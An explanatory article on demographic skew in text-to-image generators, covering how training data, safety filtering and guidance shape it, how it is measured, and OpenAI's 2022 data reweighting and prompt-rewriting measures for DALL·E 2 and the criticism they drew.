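# Reducing demographic bias in text-to-image generators, and whether it works

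## How image generators come to over-represent some groups

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Two of the best known, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, appeared in 2022. If a user repeatedly enters the prompt "a CEO", most of the pictures may show white men, while most pictures for "a nurse" may show women. This tendency to depict some groups much more often than others when the prompt names no group is called demographic skew. Outside auditors have measured it in released products since 2022. Developers have responded by reweighting training data, altering the models and adding words to users' prompts. Some critics think these measures mainly protect the companies, and others think they distort the pictures.

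### From captions to a picture

A generator learns from pictures paired with text. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.86 billion image-text pairs. LAION, a non-profit, took the image links from an archive of the public web. For captions, it used each image's "alternative text", the short description that web authors write for people who cannot see the picture. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and add that developers have since become cautious about disclosing what they train on.

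A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that a neural network can use. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Lee and Kim (2026) explain in *DebFilter* that the encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Skew can enter at this stage. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that if the encoder links "doctor" mainly with men, it has narrowed the result before image generation starts.

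The drawing itself works by removing noise. During training, developers mix each picture with random noise and have the network predict that noise. In symbols:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z_0 is the clean picture in compressed form, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. Training the network reduces the squared difference between its predicted noise and ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats, often a few dozen times. The network uses the prompt's vectors in every prediction. Early steps mostly settle the coarse layout and high-level attributes, while later ones refine texture and style. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce many faces.

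Most systems of this kind add classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt (c) and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(∅) + w · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the program uses the prediction for the prompt unchanged. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever sets images matching the prompt apart from images in general. The usual setting in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

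Some newer image generators are built into chatbots. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes one that is part of the GPT‑4o model itself. OpenAI classes it as autoregressive, meaning that it builds an output one piece at a time, predicting each from those before it.

### What the prompt leaves open and the data fill in

A prompt such as "a firefighter" does not state the person's gender, race or age, but a realistic picture of a face must show skin of some shade and features that most viewers will read as male or female. The generator fills in these details according to the statistics of its training data. If nine in ten training pictures associated with the word "firefighter" show men, roughly nine in ten generated firefighters will be men, even when the generator works as designed.

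*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic labelling on almost 200 million depictions of people in an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million captioned images. The classifier labelled about 42% of the people as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. White was the largest racial label at about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest, Black. For more than half of the people, there was no racial cue the classifier could use.

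The same team then checked whether such imbalances carry over into generated images. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the matching LAION images with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion. A linear fit between the two shares explained about 64% of the variation between categories. This is good evidence that the data matter, but it does not mean that the data cause 64% of the skew, because a generator that exaggerated every imbalance by the same proportion would also fit a straight line. The team's results on race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who were not white.

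Developers usually filter the data they collect before training, which can change the demographic mix again. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that removing violent and sexual images reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by only 6%. Another common filter uses CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that match poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of that filter on a large research dataset, reports that the filter excluded some demographic groups at higher rates than others, widening existing gaps.

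Filters do not all favour the same groups. Taylor and colleagues examined a program that scores images for beauty, which LAION used to select a subset for training. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to get a top score, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The top-scoring subset held 15,706 images with "woman" or "women" in the caption and none with "non-binary". A filter that favours glamorous portraits could still raise the share of women in a dataset overall without raising their share among images captioned "engineer".

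### Inherited skew and bias amplification

A generator can inherit its skew, or it can add to it. Bias amplification means that the skew in the generated images is greater than the skew in the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for gender with a simple formula:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification measures how much further the percentage of women is from 50% in the generated images for an occupation than in its training images. Women made up 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but only 10% of the images Stable Diffusion produced for "engineer". These percentages are 25 and 40 points from 50%, so the amplification is 15 points. Across 62 occupations and four wordings of the prompt, the average was 12.57 points.

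The team then looked at the captions. People tend to mention what they find unusual, and captions stated the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics but only 30% of the images of male mechanics. Because the test prompts don't state a gender, they should be compared with captions that don't state one either. Among images with such captions, 10% of engineers were female, the same share as in the output, so the amplification for "engineer" vanished. Average amplification across all occupations fell to 8.66 points, and to 4.35 when the team also chose the captions closest in wording to the prompts.

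So about two thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike texts. Some amplification remains, and a user who types "an engineer" still gets one woman in ten. But the diagnosis changes, because short prompts draw on the part of the data where caption writers took gender for granted. Something similar may hold for race, since captions may leave whiteness unmentioned, as Taylor and colleagues note. Smith and colleagues still use the uncorrected comparison for engineers, 25% against 10%, as their example of amplification.

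Guidance is a better candidate for true amplification. Guidance at scale w corresponds roughly to drawing images in proportion to p(x) · p(c|x)^w, where p(x) is how common an image is in general and p(c|x) is how strongly it suggests the prompt (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). As an idealised example, suppose that an empty prompt gives men and women equally often, and that "a lawyer" at w = 1 gives 75% men. A picture of a man then suggests "lawyer" three times as strongly as a picture of a woman. At w = 2 the ratio of men to women is nine to one, or 90% men, and at w = 3 it is 27 to one, or about 96%. More generally, guidance concentrates output on the most typical images for a prompt and suppresses the rarer ones (*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, 2026).

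Guidance also changes the demographic mix in real generators, though less consistently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, tested 33 occupations on Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 at five guidance scales between 1 and 5. The gap between the highest and lowest shares of women across those scales averaged 15.9 percentage points per occupation. Guidance increased the majority's share in 96% of the cases tested for occupations where most US workers are men, but in 40% for occupations where most are women.

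The formula suggests a reason, because guidance leaves the mix unchanged only when the prompt gives the same mix as the empty prompt. In FLUX.2, the mix stayed unchanged at 63% women rather than 50%. The team infer that the empty prompt leans female and that guidance pushes any prompt below 63% towards men. When they shifted the empty prompt towards men, the point of no change moved to 50% and the unevenness shrank, which supports the explanation.

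Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small models on datasets whose skew they knew. The same model's output was less skewed than its training data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. Changing the number of denoising steps also shifted the male share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", which ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. They caution against saying that a generator amplifies bias without comparing its output with its training data, because a generator that shows fewer women than the real workforce may have copied its data faithfully.

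A developer can therefore intervene in the training data, the model or the prompt. Changes to the data, the model's weights or its internal computation are model-level mitigations. Measures placed around the model, such as adding words to the prompt before the model receives it, are system-level mitigations. Training data have to be right before an expensive training run, whereas a company can change how it handles prompts at any time after release.

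### Measuring the mix

To know whether a measure works, one needs a number for how mixed the output is. A common choice is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p log p / log k

Here k is the number of groups, p is each group's share of the images, and the sum runs over all the groups (a group with no images adds nothing). The score runs from 0, when every image shows the same group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For two groups:

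| Split | Calculation, with logarithms to base 2 | H |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) | 1 |
| 80/20 | (0.8 × 0.32) + (0.2 × 2.32) | 0.72 |
| 100/0 | (1 × 0) + 0 | 0 |

The score can understate imbalance, since a set with four men for every woman still gets 0.72. It also doesn't show which group is over-represented, so 80% men and 80% women get the same score. Pooling images of different occupations can hide bias too. If every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman, the combined set can score a perfect 1.

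### Choosing a target distribution

Using entropy as the measure also implicitly treats equal shares as the target, because entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares. Any correction needs a target distribution, the mix of groups it aims to produce, and so does any measurement of unfairness. Rahman and colleagues make theirs explicit. They define the gap as the distance between the average score for masculine appearance and a reference value fixed in advance, which they set at one half with a tolerance of 0.10. By that standard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on "lawyer" (too masculine) and on a librarian prompt (too feminine), and the result for a scientist prompt was inconclusive. If the reference were the real share of men among librarians instead of one half, the same librarian pictures would give a different gap.

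For the prompt "a nurse", equal shares would make half of the nurses women. Matching the world population would give nearly the same gender split but a very different racial mix, since well over half of humanity lives in Asia. If the standard is a country's workforce, the split depends on which workers are counted. Women made up 87.8% of US nurses in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*, but 47% of all employed people in the US that year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

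| Target for "a nurse" | Women | Racial mix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | The same for every category |
| World population | About 50% | Majority Asian |
| US registered nurses | 87.8% | Needs a count of nurses by race |
| All US workers | 47% | About 75% White, 13% Black, 8% Asian |
| The user's locality | Varies | Varies |

The racial figures for all US workers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics count of non-farm employment in 2025, which records Hispanic ethnicity separately. No single set of nurses can meet all these targets. The equal-shares target also varies with the categories used. White nurses would get 14% of the images under the seven racial categories that Girrbach and colleagues use, but 20% if the three Asian categories were merged into one. Under a locality target, users in Nairobi and Oslo would see different nurses for the same prompt, and the company would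 have to know or guess where each user is.

Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which skewed pictures changed people's beliefs about who does a job. This is a reason to correct a generator that shows too few women as engineers. If users take the pictures as information about nursing, it is also a reason not to show equal numbers of men and women as nurses. Someone who thinks pictures should widen people's sense of who can be a nurse will reject the target of matching the workforce because it copies the present. This disagreement is about the purpose of the pictures, so more measurement will not settle it.

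Using the workforce as the target also creates a practical problem. A generator that matched US nursing exactly would score 0.54 on normalised entropy. If it produced four independent images at a time, all four would show women in about 59% of sets, and a user who saw one of those sets could not tell an accurate generator from one that never shows men.

### Perceived attributes

A generated person has no actual gender or race, so audits count perceived attributes, which a classifier or human annotator assigns based on appearance. For race, these labels are not very reliable. When two people labelled 648 LAION images for Girrbach and colleagues, their agreement on race was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The classifier agreed with the humans almost as well, at 0.638. Much of the uncertainty therefore lies in the categories themselves,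 and a better classifier would not remove it.

Gender labels look more reliable, partly because researchers exclude the hard cases. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with a single face to which CLIP assigned a gender with at least 90% probability, which excluded androgynous faces. They acknowledge that using two categories excludes non-binary people, but argue that guessing non-binary gender from a face would risk misrepresenting them. Their classifier also shares a component with the generator they tested, Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

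A head-count also doesn't measure how people are portrayed. The survey by Smith and colleagues lists clothing, posture and signs of wealth among the details that can follow a stereotype even when the numbers balance. It also describes two-person prompts, such as "boy feeding woman", for which generators tend to return a woman feeding a boy. An audit that only counts male and female figures would record that image as balanced.

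## April to June 2022: restricted release and reweighted training data

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI gave a small group access to DALL·E 2 and published a document describing the model's known faults, including its demographic skew. About 400 people had access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). They were OpenAI employees and board members, plus academics and artists the company had picked. They could use the model only for non-commercial purposes. In February OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws (red teaming), and one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users.

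### What OpenAI admitted at release

The document, titled "Risks and Limitations", included sample pictures. Traylor reports in *No quick fix*, an NBC News article, that the prompt "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" only women. Other samples showed white-looking men in suits for "CEO", and women for "nurse" and "personal assistant". Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reproduced some of these within a week of the release. OpenAI wrote that DALL·E 2 "inherits various biases from its training data" and called its analysis preliminary. A spokesperson told Vice that the company was still working out how to measure these biases and whether further training could reduce them.

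Early tests by the red team and OpenAI had found that the model leaned towards white men by default, sexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes, according to a May WIRED article excerpted in Machine Learning Times. The article also notes that few human faces appeared among the pandas and koalas that early users were posting online.

Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* on 18 May that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces, and to report problematic ones, while it studied the biases DALL·E 2 had inherited from its training data. Jang believed that the request had limited harm, but gave no evidence specific to bias. Jang reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible breaches of its content policy, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those. These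 figures don't measure demographic skew, because ten pictures of builders that all show men would not breach the policy. The request also kept most examples of the skew off social media, although OpenAI had already published several.

By then users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. It moved to a wider beta release in July, according to its *DALL·E 2* page.

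### Google withholds Imagen

In May, Google made a different choice and released neither the code nor a public demo of its new generator, Imagen. Human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL·E 2, according to the paper that introduced it, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022).

One reason for restricting Imagen's release was the risk of misuse for harassment and misinformation. Another was its training data, which included LAION-400M, the collection in which Girrbach and colleagues later counted people. An outside audit had already found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in that collection. The team's own small tests also showed that Imagen generally favoured lighter skin and tended to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The team gave no figures for either bias and left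 a full analysis to future work.

Imagen was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. Saharia and colleagues showed raters a real photograph and a generated picture for the same caption and asked which looked more real. Raters chose Imagen's picture about 39% of the time, or about 44% when the team left out captions that mentioned people. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

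Both companies therefore knew about the bias before anyone outside could use their models. Defending the limited release, OpenAI's head of policy research, Miles Brundage, told Vox that developers cannot predict everything and that they learn from real users. Brundage also acknowledged that some researchers wanted DALL·E 2 out because others were catching up. Vox objected that OpenAI already knew about many of the recurring problems, so the chance to learn more was a weak reason to release the model. This objection is reasonable for skew, which OpenAI could illustrate with its own samples. But a few samples don't show how large a skew is or which prompts produce it, and there was no standard way to measure either. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field badly needed agreed metrics.

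Withholding a model also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot audit a model without access to it. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to find a way to allow outside audits without opening the model to everyone. They also had less reason to hurry, since they presented Imagen as research and treated public products as largely out of scope.

### How a safety filter removed women

In June OpenAI explained what it had done to DALL·E 2's training data. The first aim was to stop the model from producing violent and sexual images. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise such images, starting from a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, and then improved them in rounds. People checked flagged images, which reduced false alarms. To find images the classifiers were missing, the team searched the dataset for pictures similar to known examples that the classifiers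 tended to get wrong.

OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly everything in the two categories, even if that meant many false alarms. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, the team trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men, while the other copy produced more images of men than of women.

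OpenAI suspected two reasons why filtering removed more images of women than of men. The original data might show women in sexualised settings more often, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers might also be biased, and flag a picture of a woman where they would pass a similar picture of a man. OpenAI did not separate the two effects, but it compared captions before and after filtering and found that the frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

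Those figures seem too small to explain the CEO pictures alone. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still make up about 48% of the mentions afterwards (0.86 ÷ 1.80). Among the kinds of pictures associated with "ceo", the filter may have removed a larger share of those showing women. Counting "man" and "woman" in captions would largely miss this, because captions often don't mention gender. Guidance may also have widened the gap. OpenAI does not say how many CEO pictures it generated, so the size of the change is uncertain.

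### Reweighting the images that remained

OpenAI left the removed pictures out and gave some of the remaining ones more weight in training, so that the overall mix would resemble that of the unfiltered data.

To find the weights, the team drew images in equal numbers from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. Let p(x) be the share of images of kind x in the unfiltered data and q(x) their share in the filtered data. Because the two datasets supply equally many images, the correct probabilities are:

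P(unfiltered | x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

P(filtered | x) = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The weight is the first divided by the second. The denominators cancel:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = p(x) / q(x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In training, the program multiplies each image's error by its weight, so this image has the same effect as four copies. Images of kind x then have a total influence of q(x) · w(x) = p(x), their share of the unfiltered set.

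OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. The full calculation is:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering, p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering, q | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| P(unfiltered given the image) | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight, p ÷ q | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share after weighting, q × w | 1/2 | 1/2 |

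Counting each dog image twice as much as each cat image restores the even mix. Nobody has to identify dogs as the affected category, since the classifier detects whatever differs between the two datasets. This is useful for a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, where a filter may have changed the proportions of many categories that nobody thought to check.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Suppose the original data held 100 images of cats and 100 of dogs, and the filter kept 50 of the cats and 25 of the dogs. A classifier powerful enough to learn the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, 75 ÷ 200 = 0.375, because each was one of 200 images and is now one of 75. With equal weights, cats would still outnumber dogs by two to one.

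OpenAI therefore wanted a classifier that could distinguish broad categories but would give uncertain predictions for individual pictures. It trained only a linear probe on top of a small version of CLIP. The probe is a very simple classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of the numbers CLIP produces for an image.

Reweighting cannot recover the variety that the filter removed. Counting each of 25 dog pictures twice restores the proportion of dogs, but the model still learns from only 25 pictures. Similarly, the remaining pictures of women count for more to make up for the missing ones, even where those looked different.

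### Results of the reweighting

OpenAI further trained its filtered-data model on the reweighted data. On the prompts where OpenAI had earlier seen extra bias, the output came much closer to that of the unfiltered model. This is the most direct test of the method because it uses generated pictures, but OpenAI published no numbers for it.

OpenAI did publish numbers for the captions. When each caption was counted according to its image's weight, the reductions of 14% and 6% in mentions of "woman" and "man" became a reduction of about 1% for one word and an increase of about 1% for the other. OpenAI's text lists the two words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which word increased. The difference is small either way. If the words had started out equally common, "woman" would make up either 49.5% or 50.5% of the mentions after reweighting.

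The probe was given only images, so it could not have produced this result just by learning to balance the words in the captions. The caption count is an indirect measure, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the improvement held for most but not all of the keywords it checked. A balanced total for "woman" could also hide a remaining shortage of women among pictures of executives.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

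OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for its next model, the company also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, according to the company, reduced the model's bias against generating women. Reweighting compensates for images that filters have already removed, whereas this change keeps more of them in the data. The system card gives no separate figures for the effect on the share of women.

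A model trained on more revealing images needs stricter checks on its output, so OpenAI added a classifier that examines every finished picture for sexual content. If it flags one, the system runs the prompt again and steers the image away from whatever triggered the flag. The rate of unintended sexual or borderline images fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to provoke them.

Checks on finished pictures can be uneven too. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) tested a filter for sexually explicit content on the output of a different generator. The filter blocked 4.8% of pictures of feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of pictures of masculine-presenting people. If the two groups were equal in number before filtering, this would lower the female share by less than half a percentage point. The paper also suggests using moderation to correct skew. If eight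 of ten pictures for a prompt show men, the system could reject three of those eight at random and generate replacements until the numbers are equal.

### The skew in the original data

Even perfect reweighting would only have returned DALL·E 2 to the mix in its unfiltered data, which OpenAI had collected from the internet. If women made up 25% of the CEOs in that data and 5% after filtering, pictures of female CEOs would get a weight of 5 and pictures of male CEOs about 0.79, which would bring the share of women back to 25%. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, calling bias in the original dataset a difficult social and technical problem that was "beyond the scope" of the post.

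OpenAI could have used the same formula to target a different mix by taking p(x) from a reference collection with the desired shares. It would then have had to choose those shares for CEOs and every other category. Using the unfiltered data as the target avoided that choice.

The samples in "Risks and Limitations" show how much skew could remain after reweighting. OpenAI describes the reweighting as part of how it prepared DALL·E 2's training data, so the model that drew only male builders in April had probably already been trained on the reweighted data. In July, OpenAI announced a system-level technique for prompts that don't specify race or gender, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

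## July 2022: OpenAI adds words to users' prompts

OpenAI announced the technique on 18 July 2022, a little over three months after it first let outsiders use DALL·E 2. The news site ForkLog reproduces the company's tweet with that date. OpenAI said it wanted pictures of people to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It said the technique applied to prompts such as "firefighter", which researchers call underspecified because they don't state race or gender. OpenAI did not explain what the technique did.

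### The announcement and the paid beta

The same post listed several other safety measures, including more accurate content filters and a ban on uploading realistic faces. OpenAI wrote that these improvements had "helped us gain confidence in the ability to invite more users". It was referring to the whole list, so the bias technique may not have been the only factor in when OpenAI widened access.

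Two days later, on 20 July, OpenAI promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite 1 million people from its waiting list over the coming weeks. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit paid for one prompt, which returned four pictures, so a bought picture cost about 3.3 cents. Users could now sell their pictures, including those made during the preview, when OpenAI had allowed only non-commercial use. Under the heading "Safety", OpenAI listed the bias technique again, this time with "CEO" as the example.

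A timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the paid beta to June, probably by mistake. The beta announcement is dated July, and an NPR story in Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022) reported the expansion the same day. By September, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

OpenAI introduced the measure shortly before it opened DALL·E 2 to paying customers. About 100,000 people had already tried the model by then, according to an article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review Japan's *OpenAI 世界最高峰のAI集団が目指す世界* (2023).

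Reporters had little information about the change. DALL·E's product manager, Joanne Jang, told NPR that OpenAI had recalibrated the algorithm so that its results showed more genders and races. Heaven wrote that DALL·E now drew on a sample dataset when a user asked for a group of people. Readers of either account would have thought that OpenAI had changed the model or its data.

### The sign experiments

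DALL·E 2 could put text in its pictures, though it spelled badly. Some users realised they could use this to detect words added to their prompts. They could submit an unfinished prompt such as "a person holding a sign that says". If the system quietly added "black" to the end, the model would receive "a person holding a sign that says black" and might paint BLACK on the sign.

*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio, a Twitter user, tried this on the day of the announcement with the prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Richard Zhang ran a similar test and also got signs reading "BLACK" or "FEMALE". In September, The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reproduced some pixel-art examples credited to "Richard", evidently Zhang.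 One came from a prompt for a stick figure in front of a sign. A stick figure has no visible race, so nothing in the prompt called for a racial word.

Baio and Zhang both concluded that the system was adding the words to the prompt. The signs repeatedly showed words about race and gender, in different styles of picture, just after OpenAI had announced a measure concerning race and gender. A single picture would have been weak evidence, because photographs of people with signs often come from protests, where "black" and "women" are common words, and the model might have learned to put those words on signs from such photographs.

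The signs did not reliably show how often this happened. The Daily Beast reports that demographic words appeared only occasionally, and Offert and Phan write that OpenAI added them to "some (but not all)" prompts. A blank or garbled sign could mean that the system had added nothing, or that the model had failed to write the added words correctly.

OpenAI then confirmed to New Scientist that it used this method, which is known as prompt rewriting. When a prompt about a person left out race and gender, the system added words for them, with weights based on the world's population.

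The statement also showed roughly what distribution OpenAI was aiming for. About half the people would be women and, if the racial weights followed the populations of the continents, most would be Asian. But no worldwide census counts people by race, so OpenAI had to choose its own categories and weights.

### How rewriting changes the mix

A rewriting system has to recognise that a prompt describes a person, check which attributes the user has already given, pick the missing ones at random and pass the longer prompt to the image model. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a version that placed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, between the user and Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-4 checked whether the prompt included a profession, whether it included a country, nationality, race or ethnicity, and whether the person was female, male or of unknown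 gender. The system then added a random race or gender where the user had given none. Because it treated a country as specifying race, "a teacher in Kenya" would get a gender but no race.

OpenAI added words to only some prompts, and a short formula shows how much difference that makes. Let b be the share of women that the model shows for a prompt when left alone, q the target share of women among the words the system adds, and t the share of prompts that it rewrites. The share of women in the output is then:

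share = t·q + (1 − t)·b

Suppose the model alone shows women in 3% of its pictures of CEOs, the target is 50%, and the system rewrites half of the prompts:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 3% = 25% + 1.5% = 26.5%

The rewritten half supplies nearly all of the women. The original gap between the model and the target was 47 percentage points, and the remaining gap is 23.5. Rewriting half of the prompts always closes half of the gap, whatever the starting point, so the most skewed occupations stay the most skewed until t is close to 1. The same rule adds men where the model shows too few. Here is the calculation for CEOs and for nurses, with an invented starting share of 97% women for nurses:

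| Share of prompts rewritten, t | Women among CEOs | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 14.75% | 85.25% |
| 0.5 | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.75 | 38.25% | 61.75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

To show 45% women among the CEOs, the system would have to rewrite about 89% of the prompts.

The formula assumes that the model follows every added word. DALL·E 2 mostly did for gender. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) prompted it for people of a stated gender in various occupations, and 5% of the pictures showed the opposite gender. If such failures affected "male" and "female" prompts equally, they would cancel out at a target of 50%. If they all affected "female" prompts, one in ten pictures from those prompts would show a man. The rewritten half would then contain 45% women instead of 50%, and the overall result would drop from 26.5% to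 24%.

In some prompts, racial words had no effect. DALL·E 2 drew white people for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator", so adding "black" to those prompts more often would not have helped. Naik and Nushi also found that image quality tended to be lower when a prompt asked for the gender the model rarely showed by default. Rewriting prompts could therefore produce the intended number of female mechanics, but in worse images than those of male mechanics.

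Another assumption is that t is the same for every prompt. A detector that recognises "a CEO" may miss "somebody running a large company", and images generated from the second prompt would then show the model's original skew. OpenAI did not say how its detector worked.

The formula gives a long-run average, but a DALL·E 2 user saw four pictures at a time. With the numbers for CEOs above, the model alone would include at least one woman in 11.5% of sets of four (1 − 0.97⁴). If the system decides separately for each picture whether to add a word, and which one, that rises to about 71% (1 − 0.735⁴). If it decides once for the whole set, a quarter of the sets are all women, a quarter are all men, and the other half are what the model would produce alone, so only about 31% of sets include a woman. Both methods average 26.5% women, but a user would notice the difference between them.

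A mild overall gender imbalance can hide sets of pictures that show only one gender. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested 14 job prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with four pictures for each. The overall gender split was 61% to 39%, but eight of the sets had no women and four had no men. When language models rewrote the prompts, the number of sets that lacked the under-represented gender fell to none with Claude, one with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama. The better rewriters named specific visible features, while the weaker ones often just added a word such as "diverse".

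Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, replace the random draw with a fixed allocation. For N pictures and a target share q for some group, their system makes about q × N pictures with that group's words in the prompt. Four CEOs at a 50% target would come from two "female" prompts and two "male" ones. The system also records the target and, where it came from statistics, the source. They tested it on four generators, one of them DALL·E 2. Anyone can then compare the result with the target by adding up the squared differences between them:

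error = Σ (p − q)²

Here p is the share of each group in the pictures. In the CEO example, the error falls from 0.44 to 0.11 when the system rewrites half of the prompts.

Nizam and Davis put racial labels in the prompts, because official statistics use them, but they measure skin tone in the pictures, because a face does not reliably show a person's race. They calculate the error only for targets set in terms of skin tone, since race and skin tone do not correspond exactly. OpenAI's world-population weights have the same problem. Even if the system added racial words in exactly the intended proportions, no one could confirm that the pictures matched.

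### "12x more likely"

OpenAI reported that users in an internal evaluation were "12x more likely" to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company did not publish the share who said so before the change, the prompts, the number of raters, or how it chose them.

Without the starting share, the figure fits very different outcomes:

| Said the images were diverse before | After | Still did not say so |
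|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 88% |
| 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 8% | 96% | 4% |

The technique fails nearly nine times in ten in the top row and almost always works in the bottom row. If OpenAI was comparing percentages, the starting share cannot have been above 8.3%, because twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%. At least 91% of the answers before the change would then have been unfavourable, and this admission about the earlier version is arguably the most informative part of the claim. If the company was comparing odds, as statisticians often do, even a rise from 50% to 92% would be roughly a twelvefold increase.

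A ratio like this also depends heavily on how bad the original output was, so a developer with a worse model can report a larger improvement. In the CEO example, rewriting half of the prompts raises the share of women from 3% to 26.5%, which is 8.8 times the starting share. If the model had started at 1%, the same rewriting would raise the share to 25.5%, which is slightly further from the target but 25.5 times the starting share.

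It is also unclear what the raters were judging. A set of four pictures can include people of diverse backgrounds even if no single picture does. OpenAI's question, as reported, was about whether there was any variety, but the technique was supposed to produce particular proportions. A set with one woman and three men might therefore count as diverse while being far from the target.

There is better evidence that the pictures changed, although it doesn't include percentages. OpenAI released pictures for "firefighter" from before and after the update. The Daily Beast reports that the pictures for "CEO" went from almost exclusively white men to a much more varied group. Offert and Phan, among the measure's harshest critics, agree that a user comparing pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen "a concrete improvement" in the distribution of gender and race.

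### The first objections, and the case for the measure

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the University of Oxford, told New Scientist that the technique was a "sticking plaster". Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, called it a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast because the bias remained in the model. Judy Wajcman of the London School of Economics, quoted by MIT Technology Review Japan, praised the effort put into technical fixes but did not regard them as a long-term solution to social bias in algorithms.

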